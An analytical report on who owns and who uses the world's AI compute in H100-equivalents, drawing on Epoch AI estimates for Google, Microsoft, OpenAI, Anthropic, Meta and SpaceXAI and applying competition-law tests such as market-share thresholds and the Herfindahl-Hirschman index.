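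The TPUs also explain how Google can own the most compute while ranking third in capital spending. Google added about 2.8 million H100e of TPUs in 2025 for around $12 billion, or $4,300 per H100e. Its purchases from Nvidia, at 9% of Nvidia's revenue, came to about $18 billion and added some 0.8 million H100e. Even excluding networking equipment, the Nvidia chips cost more than $18,000 per H100e. These are rough averages, but ranking companies by spending would clearly place Google too low.

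Assigning chips to owners will be harder from 2026 on. Until the end of 2025, every TPU could be counted as Google's, even if a customer was renting it. But in late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic ordered $21 billion worth of TPUv7s to own, and Broadcom's chief executive spoke of one gigawatt of them for 2026. Epoch AI converts that gigawatt to about 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100e, which will belong to Anthropic even though Google designed them.

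### The other large owners

On the same basis, the largest holdings at the end of 2025 were approximately as follows:

| Owner | Million H100e | Share of the 20 million sold |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.98 | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12% |
| Meta | 2.31 | 12% |
| Oracle | just over 1 | 5% |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | just over 1 | just over 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% |
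| xAI | 0.55 | 3% |

Most of the remaining sixth probably belongs to neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. CoreWeave is the largest of them. Other owners include national research laboratories and companies such as Tesla, which reported the equivalent of 120,000 H100s for training in September 2025.

The five American hyperscalers together held 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. An Epoch AI newsletter gives a slightly smaller rise, from about 60% to about two-thirds, so the increase is better established than the exact share. The rise may not continue, because Nvidia said that customers outside this group led its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026. However, Google's growing TPU purchases push the group's share up.

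Chinese companies' share of just over 5% includes Huawei's chips and the Nvidia and AMD chips that they bought officially. Epoch AI finds that this share has been shrinking, and that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute by rated speed. It estimates that another 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips reached mainland China illegally in 2024 and 2025. Adding them would raise the share to between 6% and 13%. The top of that range exceeds Amazon's or Meta's share but is about half of Google's.

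Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. These shares by location can't replace the 5%, because American hyperscalers also build data centres abroad and Chinese companies rent chips in other countries.

### Counting servers and electricity

Before anyone published estimates like these, people judged Google's size by its servers or its electricity. The 2014 figure of 2 to 3% of the world's servers relied on data that was already several years old, so it assumed that Google had since grown about as fast as the rest of the industry. The electricity check started from the claim that Google used 1% of all data-centre electricity and was twice as efficient as the average data centre:

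share of capacity = share of electricity × relative efficiency = 1% × 2 = 2%

The 1% appears to come from a 2011 study by Jonathan Koomey, a researcher on the energy use of computers, who estimated that Google used less than 1% of the world's data-centre electricity. That would make 2% an upper figure.

The formula works only if "efficiency" means computation per unit of electricity. Data-centre operators often use the word more narrowly, to mean how little electricity they lose to cooling and power conversion. If Google's advantage was of that kind, the calculation also assumes that its servers did as much work per watt as anyone else's. Electricity use also reflects how much a company runs its computers rather than their capacity, so a company that keeps its machines busy will look larger than one with the same machines standing idle.

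Electricity is a better guide to computing power when a fleet contains only AI chips. Each megawatt of IT power (the power drawn by the computing equipment) runs about 750 H100e of Trainium2 chips or 1,000 H100e of Google's TPUs, according to Epoch AI. The gap between chip generations is larger. Epoch AI's figures are about 690 H100e per megawatt for Hopper chips and 1,210 for Blackwell, so an analyst who knows a fleet's power but not its mix of chips could be wrong by a factor of 1.75.

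Epoch AI estimated CoreWeave's computing power partly from its power capacity. CoreWeave told investors that it had added 197,000 GPUs, nearly all of them Hoppers, and 290 megawatts in 2024, or 1,472 watts per GPU. For 2025 it disclosed only its power capacity, which rose from 360 to 850 megawatts. Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave bought chips in the same proportions as Nvidia sold them, and estimated that it had 781,000 H100e in operation. Another 70,000 or so were probably waiting to be installed. The Abilene campus runs 864 H100e per megawatt, and at that ratio CoreWeave's 850 megawatts would support 734,000, only 6% less than the estimate. The estimated fleet would also have earned about $4.9 billion in rent over the year, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

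### Common errors

People easily mistake large orders reported in the news for deliveries. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 Blackwell chips for Abilene. The site had about 100,000 of them in September 2025 and still did not have all 400,000 by April 2026. Counting the whole order would have added about 760,000 H100e to the estimate for a company that owned just over a million. The reported price was also suspicious, since 400,000 of these chips should have cost about $20 billion, including networking. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists deployed, installing and announced chips separately to avoid counting orders as deliveries.

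Assuming that all capital spending goes to chips produces even larger errors. Microsoft's $110 billion would buy 4.4 million H100s at $25,000 each, so the company would have bought more in one year than it is thought to own in total. Much of the money goes to land, buildings, power supply and ordinary servers.

Rated speed can also mislead, even when the number of chips is right. H100e conversions work best for training, according to Epoch AI. For inference, Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, applied the index mentioned earlier to the chips sold so far. According to a Russian news report on the results, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Blackwell chips had 50% of the world's rated compute in mid-2026 but about 73% of its capacity to run AI agents. On this index, one GB300 (a Blackwell chip) equals eight H200s (Hopper chips). In a test with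 one real model, however, the GB300 produced only about half the predicted output.

Google's overall share might change less than you would expect from these numbers. TPUv7 chips provided about 14% of the world's inference capacity. If Google also owned 9% of the Blackwell chips, in line with its estimated purchases in 2025, those would add 7 percentage points, for a total of about 21% before counting its older TPUs. However, some of the TPUv7s may already have belonged to Anthropic.

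Double counting of rented chips is hardest to avoid when cloud companies rent from each other. Two customers accounted for 45% and 20% of CoreWeave's revenue in early 2026, and Epoch AI is almost certain that they were Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft rents out some of the capacity it gets from neoclouds such as CoreWeave, so the same chip could be counted in CoreWeave's fleet, in Microsoft's cloud and in the compute of the developer that uses it. Epoch AI avoids double counting by assigning each chip only to the cloud company that provides it.

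## Estimating what a developer can use

If every chip is assigned to its owner, OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have almost no computing power, although OpenAI alone was serving around a billion users on rented machines. The same method overstates what Google's and Meta's AI laboratories have, because each can use only part of its parent company's chips. Google DeepMind shares Google's chips with advertising, search and the outside companies that rent from Google Cloud. Meta Superintelligence Labs shares Meta's chips with the systems that choose which posts and adverts people see on Facebook and Instagram.

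Epoch AI has estimated the compute used at the end of 2025 by these four developers and by SpaceXAI, which was called xAI until SpaceX bought it. It published the estimates in September 2026 and had not updated them by late November, according to its *Leading AI companies*. The evidence is very uneven. OpenAI has disclosed its total power capacity, while the figures for DeepMind and Meta's laboratory depend heavily on guesses about how their parent companies divide their chips.

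### OpenAI, from its electricity

OpenAI reported 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, though its chart marks the last figure as an estimate. None of the other four has published a similar series. Converting gigawatts into H100e requires knowing which chips were drawing the power, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed.

Epoch AI infers which chips OpenAI has by looking at Nvidia's sales. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips, on contracts that last several years, so it keeps its older chips and adds whatever Nvidia is selling. Epoch AI therefore assumes the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix as Nvidia's sales, after a delay for installation. Suppose OpenAI added 100 megawatts in a year when Nvidia sold a million H100s drawing 1,500 watts each and a million older A100s drawing 1,000 watts each. The H100s would account for 60% of the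 power, so OpenAI would have added 60 megawatts of H100s and 40 megawatts of A100s, or 40,000 chips of each kind.

By the end of 2025, this method gives OpenAI about 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell chip. With its share of the server and networking equipment, a Hopper chip draws about 1,453 watts and a Blackwell chip about 2,090. A Blackwell chip counts as 2.53 H100e, so the average is

(1.48 × 1 + 1 × 2.53) H100e ÷ (1.48 × 1,453 + 1 × 2,090) watts = about 945 H100e per megawatt

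and 1,900 megawatts would run 1.8 million H100e. Epoch AI's full model gives 1.74 million, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. It also includes some A100s, which this short version leaves out, and it allows for errors in the power figure.

The biggest potential source of error is the interpretation of what OpenAI meant by capacity. Epoch AI takes the figures to be IT power, which is what the technology industry usually quotes. If they included all the power used by the buildings, the computing equipment would have drawn less by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7, and the estimate would fall to between 1.0 and 1.6 million H100e. Epoch AI gives this reading a 10% chance.

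The chip mix matters about as much. The same 1,900 megawatts would run 1.3 million H100e if every chip were a Hopper and 2.3 million if every chip were a Blackwell. OpenAI added more than two-thirds of its power in 2025, just as Nvidia's customers were switching from Hopper to Blackwell, so assuming the chips were installed a few months earlier or later changes the estimate. Overheating racks delayed many Blackwell installations early that year. OpenAI had also agreed to use AMD's chips, Amazon's Trainium and a custom chip from Broadcom, but Epoch AI assumes that none of them reached a significant scale before 2026.

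### OpenAI, from its bills

The other route starts from money. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Cloud companies charge by the chip-hour, and a year has 8,760 hours, so

H100e = yearly rate of spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760)

The formula uses the rate of spending at the end of December, not the total for the year. OpenAI's spending was growing 2.4-fold a year, so it was renting far more chips in December than in January. If that growth was smooth, OpenAI was spending at a rate of about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, that pays for 1.64 million H100e, which is the median from Epoch AI's spending model. Using the year's total of $16.3 billion would give 1.1 million, roughly the average fleet over the year.

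This result depends on a price that OpenAI hasn't published. The same spending pays for 2.1 million H100e at $1.30 per hour, about what a long contract for an H100 cost in August 2025, but only 1.1 million at $2.50. The timing of the growth is also uncertain, and a cloud bill may include storage and other services. The interval is therefore wider, at 1.14 to 2.41 million.

The two methods agree well for 2025 but less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 H100e and the power method gives 384,000. Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI disclosed its capacity for those dates. The agreement for 2025 makes a large misreading of the 1.9 gigawatt figure less likely. But both methods miss chips that appear in neither OpenAI's power figures nor its bills, such as those Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers.

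In its annual report, Nvidia also attributes "a meaningful amount" of its revenue to cloud purchases by a single "AI research and deployment company", almost certainly OpenAI. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e would be about 13% of everything Nvidia had sold by then. That share fits the description, but so would many others.

### Google DeepMind

Epoch AI has no power figure or bill for DeepMind, so it starts with all the computing power Google owns and subtracts what DeepMind doesn't use. About 69% of Google's 4.98 million H100e was installed and running at the end of 2025, which leaves 3.42 million. Google's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served Google Cloud in 2025.

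That doesn't mean DeepMind had the other half. Google Cloud also sells access to Gemini, DeepMind's family of models, and Epoch AI counts the chips that run those models as DeepMind's. The internal half includes DeepMind's research and the consumer versions of Gemini, but also advertising, maps and translation. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind had 35% of the Cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

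3.42 million × (0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57) = 3.42 million × 0.46 = about 1.57 million H100e

The full simulation gives 1.58 million, with an interval of 1.01 to 2.55 million. Dividing the whole fleet in these proportions gives:

| Use of Google's chips at the end of 2025 | Million H100e |
|---|---|
| Not yet running | 1.56 |
| Google Cloud: outside customers and other companies' models | 1.11 |
| Google Cloud: Gemini for businesses | 0.60 |
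| Internal: DeepMind's research and consumer versions of Gemini | 0.97 |
| Internal: advertising and other products | 0.74 |

Google disclosed only one of the inputs, the half-and-half split, and didn't say whether it was dividing power, money or operations per second. The size of the fleet is an estimate from sales, and the share that is running follows from an assumed installation delay. The 35% and 57% are guesses. Epoch AI thinks DeepMind's overall share of the running fleet could be from 32% to 67%. With everything else fixed, that range would put DeepMind between 1.1 and 2.3 million H100e.

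Some evidence supports the guesses. Anthropic and OpenAI both appear to sell more AI to businesses than Google does, and all of Anthropic's inference probably took less than a million H100e. Gemini for businesses therefore probably also took less than a million H100e, which is about half of the Cloud portion.

For the internal half, Epoch AI uses a line in the accounts of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that consists mainly of shared AI research. It came to $16.8 billion in 2025, close to the $19 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development, for which it used roughly 900,000 H100e. DeepMind should get more computing power per dollar, because it mostly uses Google's own TPUs and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. But the Alphabet figure also includes salaries, legal costs and philanthropy, so it is evidence of a large allocation but can't be used to work out its size.

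SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put DeepMind's training at about 40% of all Google's compute. On Epoch AI's figures, that would be 1.37 million H100e. Only 0.34 million of the half Google uses internally would be left for consumer Gemini, advertising and everything else. This is hard to believe, since Google's advertising business is about as large as Meta's, and Meta uses a great many chips to select adverts. Either the 40% is too high or Google's half-and-half split doesn't mean what it seems to.

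The installation delay could also change the ranking. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Google had around 4 million H100e running, not 3.42 million. If the fleet were divided the same way, DeepMind would have had 1.84 million, slightly more than OpenAI.

### Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI

The main evidence on Anthropic's capacity is a memo to investors from OpenAI, a competitor, which put it at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that Trainium2 chips drew just over half of this power and that Nvidia chips and TPUs drew the rest, which gives an average of 865 H100e per megawatt and a total of 1.19 million H100e (0.84 to 1.72 million). OpenAI had an interest in making Anthropic's capacity look small, because it was using its own lead in compute as a selling point, as Kim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*.

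Anthropic's spending nevertheless suggests a smaller fleet. Epoch AI used a press report that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) cites a draft prospectus for Anthropic's public share sale that gives $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure. That is about 45% of OpenAI's cloud bill, whereas the memo puts Anthropic's power at 74% of OpenAI's.

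Anthropic's spending had roughly tripled in a year, so by the end of December it was probably spending at a rate of about $12 billion a year. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, the price that fits OpenAI, this would pay for only about 810,000 H100e, just below Epoch AI's interval. The estimate of 1.19 million H100e can be right only if Anthropic paid as little as about $1.16 per H100e-hour, which is possible because Trainium chips and TPUs are cheaper than Nvidia's chips.

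Evidence from data centres favours the larger estimate of Anthropic's fleet. Epoch AI estimates that Project Rainier, the Trainium campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, had about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025. An Amazon site in Mississippi, probably also for Anthropic, had another 200,000. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it was using over one million Trainium2 chips, or about 660,000 H100e. Some of these may have arrived after December, but the figure doesn't include the Nvidia chips and TPUs that Anthropic also rents. A total well below a million H100e therefore seems unlikely.

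Epoch AI uses the same kind of reasoning for Meta's laboratory as for DeepMind. About 74% of Meta's 2.31 million H100e were running, and Epoch AI assumes the laboratory had 52% of those, or roughly 890,000. It adds about 90,000 for chips that Meta rented, though there is a fair chance that none of these were available before 2026. The median estimate for the laboratory is 1.0 million H100e, with an interval of 0.61 to 1.64 million.

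Epoch AI describes the 52% as a rough judgement. Analysts guessed in mid-2025 that recommendation systems took 50 to 60% of Meta's GPUs. Early that year, Meta said most of its capital spending would go to its core business, but only part of that spending buys AI chips, so we can't tell from this how Meta divided its chips. Meta then spent heavily on hiring AI researchers and promised them "industry-leading levels of compute". That suggests a larger share for them by December, but Meta didn't give a number.

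SpaceXAI has the smallest fleet, and the evidence for its size is the best. SpaceX has published chip counts for Colossus 1 and its successor, Colossus 2. Together the two sites had 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI adds about 61,000 for smaller sites and rented chips, which gives the total of 615,000 that it published when it introduced the estimates. Its documentation gives 635,000 because it allows for a one-in-three chance that some of Colossus 2's next phase was already running.

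### Shares of the world's running chips

The five developers together had 6.13 million H100e at the end of 2025. If installation takes one quarter, 16 million H100e were running worldwide at that time, so the five had 38% of the total.

Dividing the same sum by 12 million, the world total for a two-quarter delay, mixes two assumptions about the delay, so the resulting 51% does not show that the five had a majority. OpenAI's estimate starts from capacity that was already available to it, so a longer delay would barely change that estimate. The DeepMind and Meta estimates start from chips their parents had bought, and Epoch AI had already reduced those estimates using a typical delay of about one quarter. If installation took two quarters, less of Google's and Meta's hardware would have been running, so their estimates would be lower too.

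The correction is simple to make. With a two-quarter delay, Epoch AI's models have about 55% of Google's chips running instead of 69%, and 62% of Meta's instead of 74%. DeepMind then has 1.26 million H100e and Meta's laboratory about 0.84 million:

| Developer | Central estimate, million H100e | Share of 16 million, one-quarter delay | Share of 12 million, two-quarter delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 11% | 15% |
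| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 10% | 10 or 11% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 6% | 7% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 4% | 5% |
| All five | 6.13 | 38% | 47% |

A longer delay barely changes DeepMind's share, because it shrinks DeepMind's fleet and the world's by similar proportions. The 47% may still be slightly high, since a longer delay would also mean fewer Blackwell chips in OpenAI's mix.

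Neither column includes the uncertainty in the five estimates. If their errors are independent, the sum has a 90% interval of very roughly 5.2 to 7.5 million H100e, which is 33 to 47% of 16 million. With the longer delay, the five developers' share could exceed half. Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. It suggested that much of the rest went to recommendation systems, smaller developers, and models for images, biology and robotics.

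### Models that cloud companies serve

These shares leave out some of the chips that run OpenAI's models. A business can buy access to a model from its developer or from a cloud company such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google, which runs the model in its own data centres and bills the customer. People disagree about whether the chips a cloud company uses for this count as the developer's compute.

One reason to count these chips is that they do the same work as the developer's other inference chips. OpenAI uses part of its own fleet to answer customers because they pay, and Microsoft servers that answer the same requests also earned OpenAI money. The main objection is that OpenAI may have no say over how Microsoft uses these chips, in which case it couldn't move them from customer requests to research. OpenAI also earned much less from them. Until 2026 it received 20% of the revenue, and after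 the companies renegotiated in April 2026 it received none.

Epoch AI follows each developer's accounts in deciding whether to count the chips that cloud companies use to serve its models. OpenAI didn't pay for the chips Microsoft used to serve its models and recorded only its 20% share as revenue, so Epoch AI excludes those chips. Anthropic pays for the compute when Amazon, Google or Microsoft serves its models and records the customer's whole payment as revenue, so Epoch AI includes those chips. The two published figures are therefore not quite comparable.

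The excluded chips might add about 25% to OpenAI's total, bringing it to 2.2 million H100e, or 14% of 16 million. Epoch AI gave 50% as an upper bound in May 2026, while its September documentation treats 25% as a high estimate.

For Anthropic, the adjustment has to be estimated from its payments to cloud companies. It reportedly paid them $360 million in 2025 as their share of revenue from sales through their platforms. If that share was 20 to 40%, customers paid $0.9 to 1.8 billion. Epoch AI uses a figure of roughly $1 billion, which is 20 to 25% of Anthropic's revenue. Most of Anthropic's compute went to research and training, so serving these customers took only about 10% of the total. Excluding that 10%, Anthropic would have had about 1.07 million H100e.

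OpenAI had 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic, according to the published figures. The gap widens if both companies' compute is counted the same way. Excluding the chips that cloud companies use to serve the models raises the ratio to 1.6, and including them raises it to 1.8.

Sales through cloud companies made up only 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 but 48% in the first six months of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). But Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates from the same filing that serving paying customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in that period. If customers who buy through cloud companies use computing power in proportion to what they pay, they accounted for at most 13% of that spending, not much more than the year before.

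Which rule is better depends on the claim. Microsoft's chips should be included in an estimate of how much of the world's compute runs OpenAI's models. They should be included in an estimate of what OpenAI could train, or how much compute it could move to other work, only if OpenAI can show that it decides what they do.

### Evidence from 2026

No one seems to have published comparable estimates in H100e for a later date, but there are many new figures on spending. The figures below are plans and forecasts rather than counts of running chips. In testimony, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the company's 2026 compute budget at $50 billion, about three times what it spent in 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. Epoch thought this would roughly quadruple their computing power, bringing OpenAI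 to about 7 million H100e.

Anthropic reported spending $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), $18.8 billion in the first nine months. It therefore spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, a rate of almost $40 billion a year. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But Anthropic does not disclose its capacity in gigawatts or its mix of chip types, as Tom's Hardware points out, so the size of its fleet still has to be estimated from its spending and the price of compute.

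By 2026, a single price is no longer enough to estimate capacity from spending. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, $40 billion a year would pay for about 2.7 million H100e. But CNN Chile reports that $5 billion of the third-quarter spending went on short-term capacity, which cost Anthropic significantly more than capacity under its long contracts. Google's deal with SpaceX gives a rough idea of how much more. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month, from October 2026, for 110,000 GPUs. These are probably Blackwells, equivalent to about 280,000 H100e, so the price is about $4.50 per H100e-hour.

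If Anthropic paid that much for its short-term capacity and $1.16 to $1.70 for the rest, it had about 1.8 to 2.4 million H100e during the third quarter. This calculation is rough, but known additions support it. Anthropic had rented all 276,000 H100e of Colossus 1, and Epoch AI estimates that Project Rainier's Indiana campus grew by 200,000 H100e in the first half of the year. Adding these to the 1.19 million gives about 1.67 million, not counting Anthropic's part of Colossus 2 or its new capacity from CoreWeave and Google.

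The world's AI compute was also growing, by 2.6-fold in a year according to Epoch AI, or about 1.9-fold in eight months. Anthropic's share in the third quarter was therefore probably still near the 7% it had at the end of 2025. Much of its extra spending went on higher prices.

Spending commitments are an even worse guide. The Korea Times reported in September that Anthropic planned to spend $518 billion on computing and related obligations in the coming year. Anthropic's amended November filing lists about $895 billion in commitments, but according to CNN Chile only $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September. Most of the rest is for capacity that Anthropic can't use yet. For example, Anthropic has secured up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon but expects nearly 1 gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 chips to be online by the end of 2026. That gigawatt would be about 750,000 H100e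 if all the chips had Trainium2's efficiency.

Google expected to divide its compute in 2026 much as it had in 2025, with just over half going to Google Cloud. Raising Cloud's share to 55% would lower DeepMind's share of the running fleet by only about one percentage point. The 2026 figure therefore depends mainly on how fast Google's fleet has grown and on the same two guesses as before.

SpaceXAI's position has changed most. Its two Colossus sites had grown to around 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026. Epoch AI forecasts that Colossus 2 alone will reach about 1.8 million by early 2027, which would bring the two sites to about 2.1 million, nearly four times their capacity at the end of 2025. But SpaceX now rents computing power to Anthropic and Google. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's prospectus, which describes an original agreement with Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Tom's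 Hardware puts Anthropic's payments at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers the full capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. At the rate Google agreed to pay, that would rent about 940,000 H100e. Subtracting this and Google's 280,000 would leave SpaceXAI with about 850,000, compared with just over 600,000 at the end of 2025.

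## Deciding whether a share amounts to control

No law or research convention sets the share of the world's compute that amounts to control. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* aims to describe which companies control AI compute, but it assigns chips to owners informally and gives no threshold. Anyone who says that a company controls a large part of the world's compute is therefore applying a test of their own choosing, usually without stating it.

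At least five tests of control are reasonable. A company might have control if it holds more than half of the world's computing power, or some stated multiple of what its nearest rival holds. It might have control if it can deny rivals the capacity they need, or if it takes most of each year's new supply. It might also have control if it has the legal right and the physical means to switch the machines off. The same company can pass some of these tests and fail others.

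### The tests on the figures for the end of 2025

The first column of results is for the largest owner, and the second is for the largest user among the five developers that Epoch AI covers. Nvidia is included because it sells most of the chips.

| Test | Google, as owner | OpenAI, as user | Nvidia, as seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the total | 25% of capacity sold | 11% of capacity running | more than 66% of capacity sold |
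| Size relative to the nearest rival | 1.4 times Microsoft | 1.1 times DeepMind | 3 times Google |
| Share of new capacity | about 27% in 2025 | about 13% in 2025 | 65.5% in the last quarter |

Nvidia is the only company that passes the majority test, and it has already sold the chips in question. Google would have needed twice its fleet to pass, and even the upper end of the interval for its share is only 29%. Google, Microsoft and Amazon together owned 55%, but they compete for the same cloud customers, so their combined share gives control only if they act together. The five developers together used 38% if installation takes one quarter. If it takes two quarters, their share is 51%, or about 47% once the estimates for DeepMind and Meta are lowered to allow for the longer delay.

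OpenAI ranks first among users only because Epoch AI counts DeepMind separately from the rest of Google. Google as a whole, including its advertising systems, used about 2.3 million H100e, or 14% of running capacity, for its own work and its own models. Meta as a whole used about 1.8 million, slightly more than OpenAI. These company-wide figures are better for judging how much computing power one management can direct.

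The second test requires someone to choose the factor. Britain's Naval Defence Act of 1889 applied a rule of this kind to warships, aiming for a fleet at least as strong as the next two navies combined. Google's 5 million H100e would fail that standard, since Microsoft and Amazon had about 6 million between them. Nvidia would pass on chip shipments. According to Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Nvidia shipped nearly twice as much in the last quarter of 2025 as all the other designers in that count combined. Google shipped 976,000 H100e, a third of Nvidia's total.

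No company came close to taking most of the computing capacity added in 2025, though the figures are rough. Google bought about 3.6 million H100e that year. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled, so buyers added about 13 million in total. Among users of computing power, OpenAI added about 1.4 million H100e. Anthropic added nearly a million, up from the mere 209,000 that Epoch AI estimates it had at the end of 2024. If running capacity also tripled, the two developers together took about 22% of what came into use.

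### Denying rivals what they need

Electricity regulators have a test for denial. They call a supplier pivotal if the market can't meet demand without it:

total capacity − the supplier's capacity < demand

Compute is so scarce that this test is too easy to pass. When every chip is in use, even a small cloud company is pivotal by the formula. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* cites a SemiAnalysis finding that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year. Established suppliers were asking for multi-year contracts and larger down payments, and one small developer, Arcee, lost a capacity deal when its partner's data centre was delayed.

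The share of a particular rival's capacity that one owner supplies is more informative. Amazon owned about 12% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but its Trainium2 chips supplied nearly half of Anthropic's, on Epoch AI's assumptions about Anthropic's power use. Amazon could therefore have greatly harmed Anthropic, even though its share of the world's compute fails every other test in the table. Google, with twice Amazon's share, could have denied outside customers the roughly 1.1 million H100e it rented to them, about 7% of the world's running chips. It could not have done similar harm to OpenAI, which relied mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave.

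A company's market share shows little about how much others depend on it. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, based its case to America's Federal Trade Commission (FTC) mainly on this dependence. It argued that new companies need compute credits or contracts from the large technology firms to enter the field, and that high switching costs then keep customers from changing provider. It asked the FTC to consider structural remedies against the largest cloud companies.

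### Tests from competition law

Competition law has the most developed rules for inferring power from size. In Europe, a company is dominant if it can act to an appreciable extent independently of its competitors and customers. Since the AKZO judgment of 1991, the EU's courts have presumed dominance at a market share of 50% unless the circumstances are exceptional. The European Commission said in its 2009 guidance that dominance is unlikely below 40%, but the courts have upheld a finding that British Airways was dominant with a share just under that.

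American courts require a larger share. In the Alcoa case of 1945, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% was enough for a monopoly, that 60 or 64% was doubtful, and that 33% was certainly not enough. Courts today rarely find monopoly power below 50%. Google's 25% is therefore too low for a presumption in either Europe or the United States, and so is every other developer's share.

German law also presumes that a group of companies is jointly dominant when three or fewer have half of a market, or when five or fewer have two-thirds. The three largest owners of AI compute had 55% and the five American hyperscalers had 71%, so each group would meet its threshold if AI compute were a single market. The companies can rebut the presumption by showing that they really compete with one another.

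Merger law uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of every company's percentage share. It runs from near zero, for a market of many tiny companies, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Squaring gives large companies more weight. For the five hyperscalers at the end of 2025,

24.9² + 17.5² + 12.5² + 11.6² + 5.1² = about 1,240

Adding CoreWeave and xAI raises the index to about 1,265. If all Chinese companies were one owner and nobody in the unidentified remainder was larger than xAI, the index would still be below 1,350.

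Under the merger guidelines that the American agencies issued in 2023, and kept after the change of administration in 2025, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. The Department of Justice considers a market between 1,000 and 1,800 moderately concentrated, and ownership of AI compute falls in the lower half of that range. The agencies presume a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged company more than 30% of the market. A merger between companies with shares of a% and b% raises the index by 2ab points. Google and Amazon would add about 620 points, bringing the index to nearly 1,900, and would have a combined share of 37%, so their merger would exceed all three thresholds. Microsoft and Oracle would add about 180 points but exceed neither the 1,800 nor the 30% threshold.

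A 5% error in the world total changes the index by about 10%. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that its ownership data had overcounted by about a million H100e because it had not subtracted some of Oracle's chips from the "Other" category. With that error, the same five fleets would give an index of about 1,130.

The index is even more sensitive to what counts as the market. If the market includes all users of running compute, the five developers contribute only about 325 points. If it includes only those five, the index is about 2,200, which is highly concentrated under the guidelines. But five equal companies would score 2,000, so the figure is high mostly because everyone else is left out.

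Competition authorities designed these tests to find companies that could raise prices or shut out competitors. They define a market by asking what customers would switch to if the price rose, but much of the world's compute isn't for sale. Meta has no cloud business, and Google keeps many of its chips for its own work. A proper index for rented AI compute would leave those chips out, and nobody seems to have published the market shares needed to calculate it.

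The index also treats chip owners as separate, so it doesn't capture the ties between them, such as leases and investments. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that Amazon has an economic stake of roughly 9% in Anthropic. In its filing for a share sale, Anthropic describes its cloud providers as investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors. It warns that they can see its pricing and could favour their own models, and that these ties have attracted antitrust scrutiny.

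Even a finding of dominance would not resolve concerns about powerful AI, because European law allows a company to be dominant and forbids only abuse of that position. And whether a developer has enough compute to make a dangerous model depends on the amount it has, not its share of the world's total.

### Owners, tenants, chipmakers and states

An owner can cut the power to its machines, and it decides what runs on those it hasn't rented out. It also decides how much computing its own staff get. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the AI researcher Noam Shazeer. According to Hindustan Times, he later told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's computing allocation in favour of another project, and he left for OpenAI soon afterwards. An owner can also refuse to renew a lease, but during the lease it may have little legal right to do what it physically can. SemiAnalysis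 says that Google agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million TPUs and kept no right to take them back, according to 蕃新聞's *OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局 Google算力策略失誤跌落第五* (2026).

Epoch AI notes that outside investors or data-centre developers own part of some sites it assigns to a single company, including some of xAI's, and that other sites are collateral for loans. A lender doesn't decide which model is trained at a site, but it may be able to take the building if the borrower defaults.

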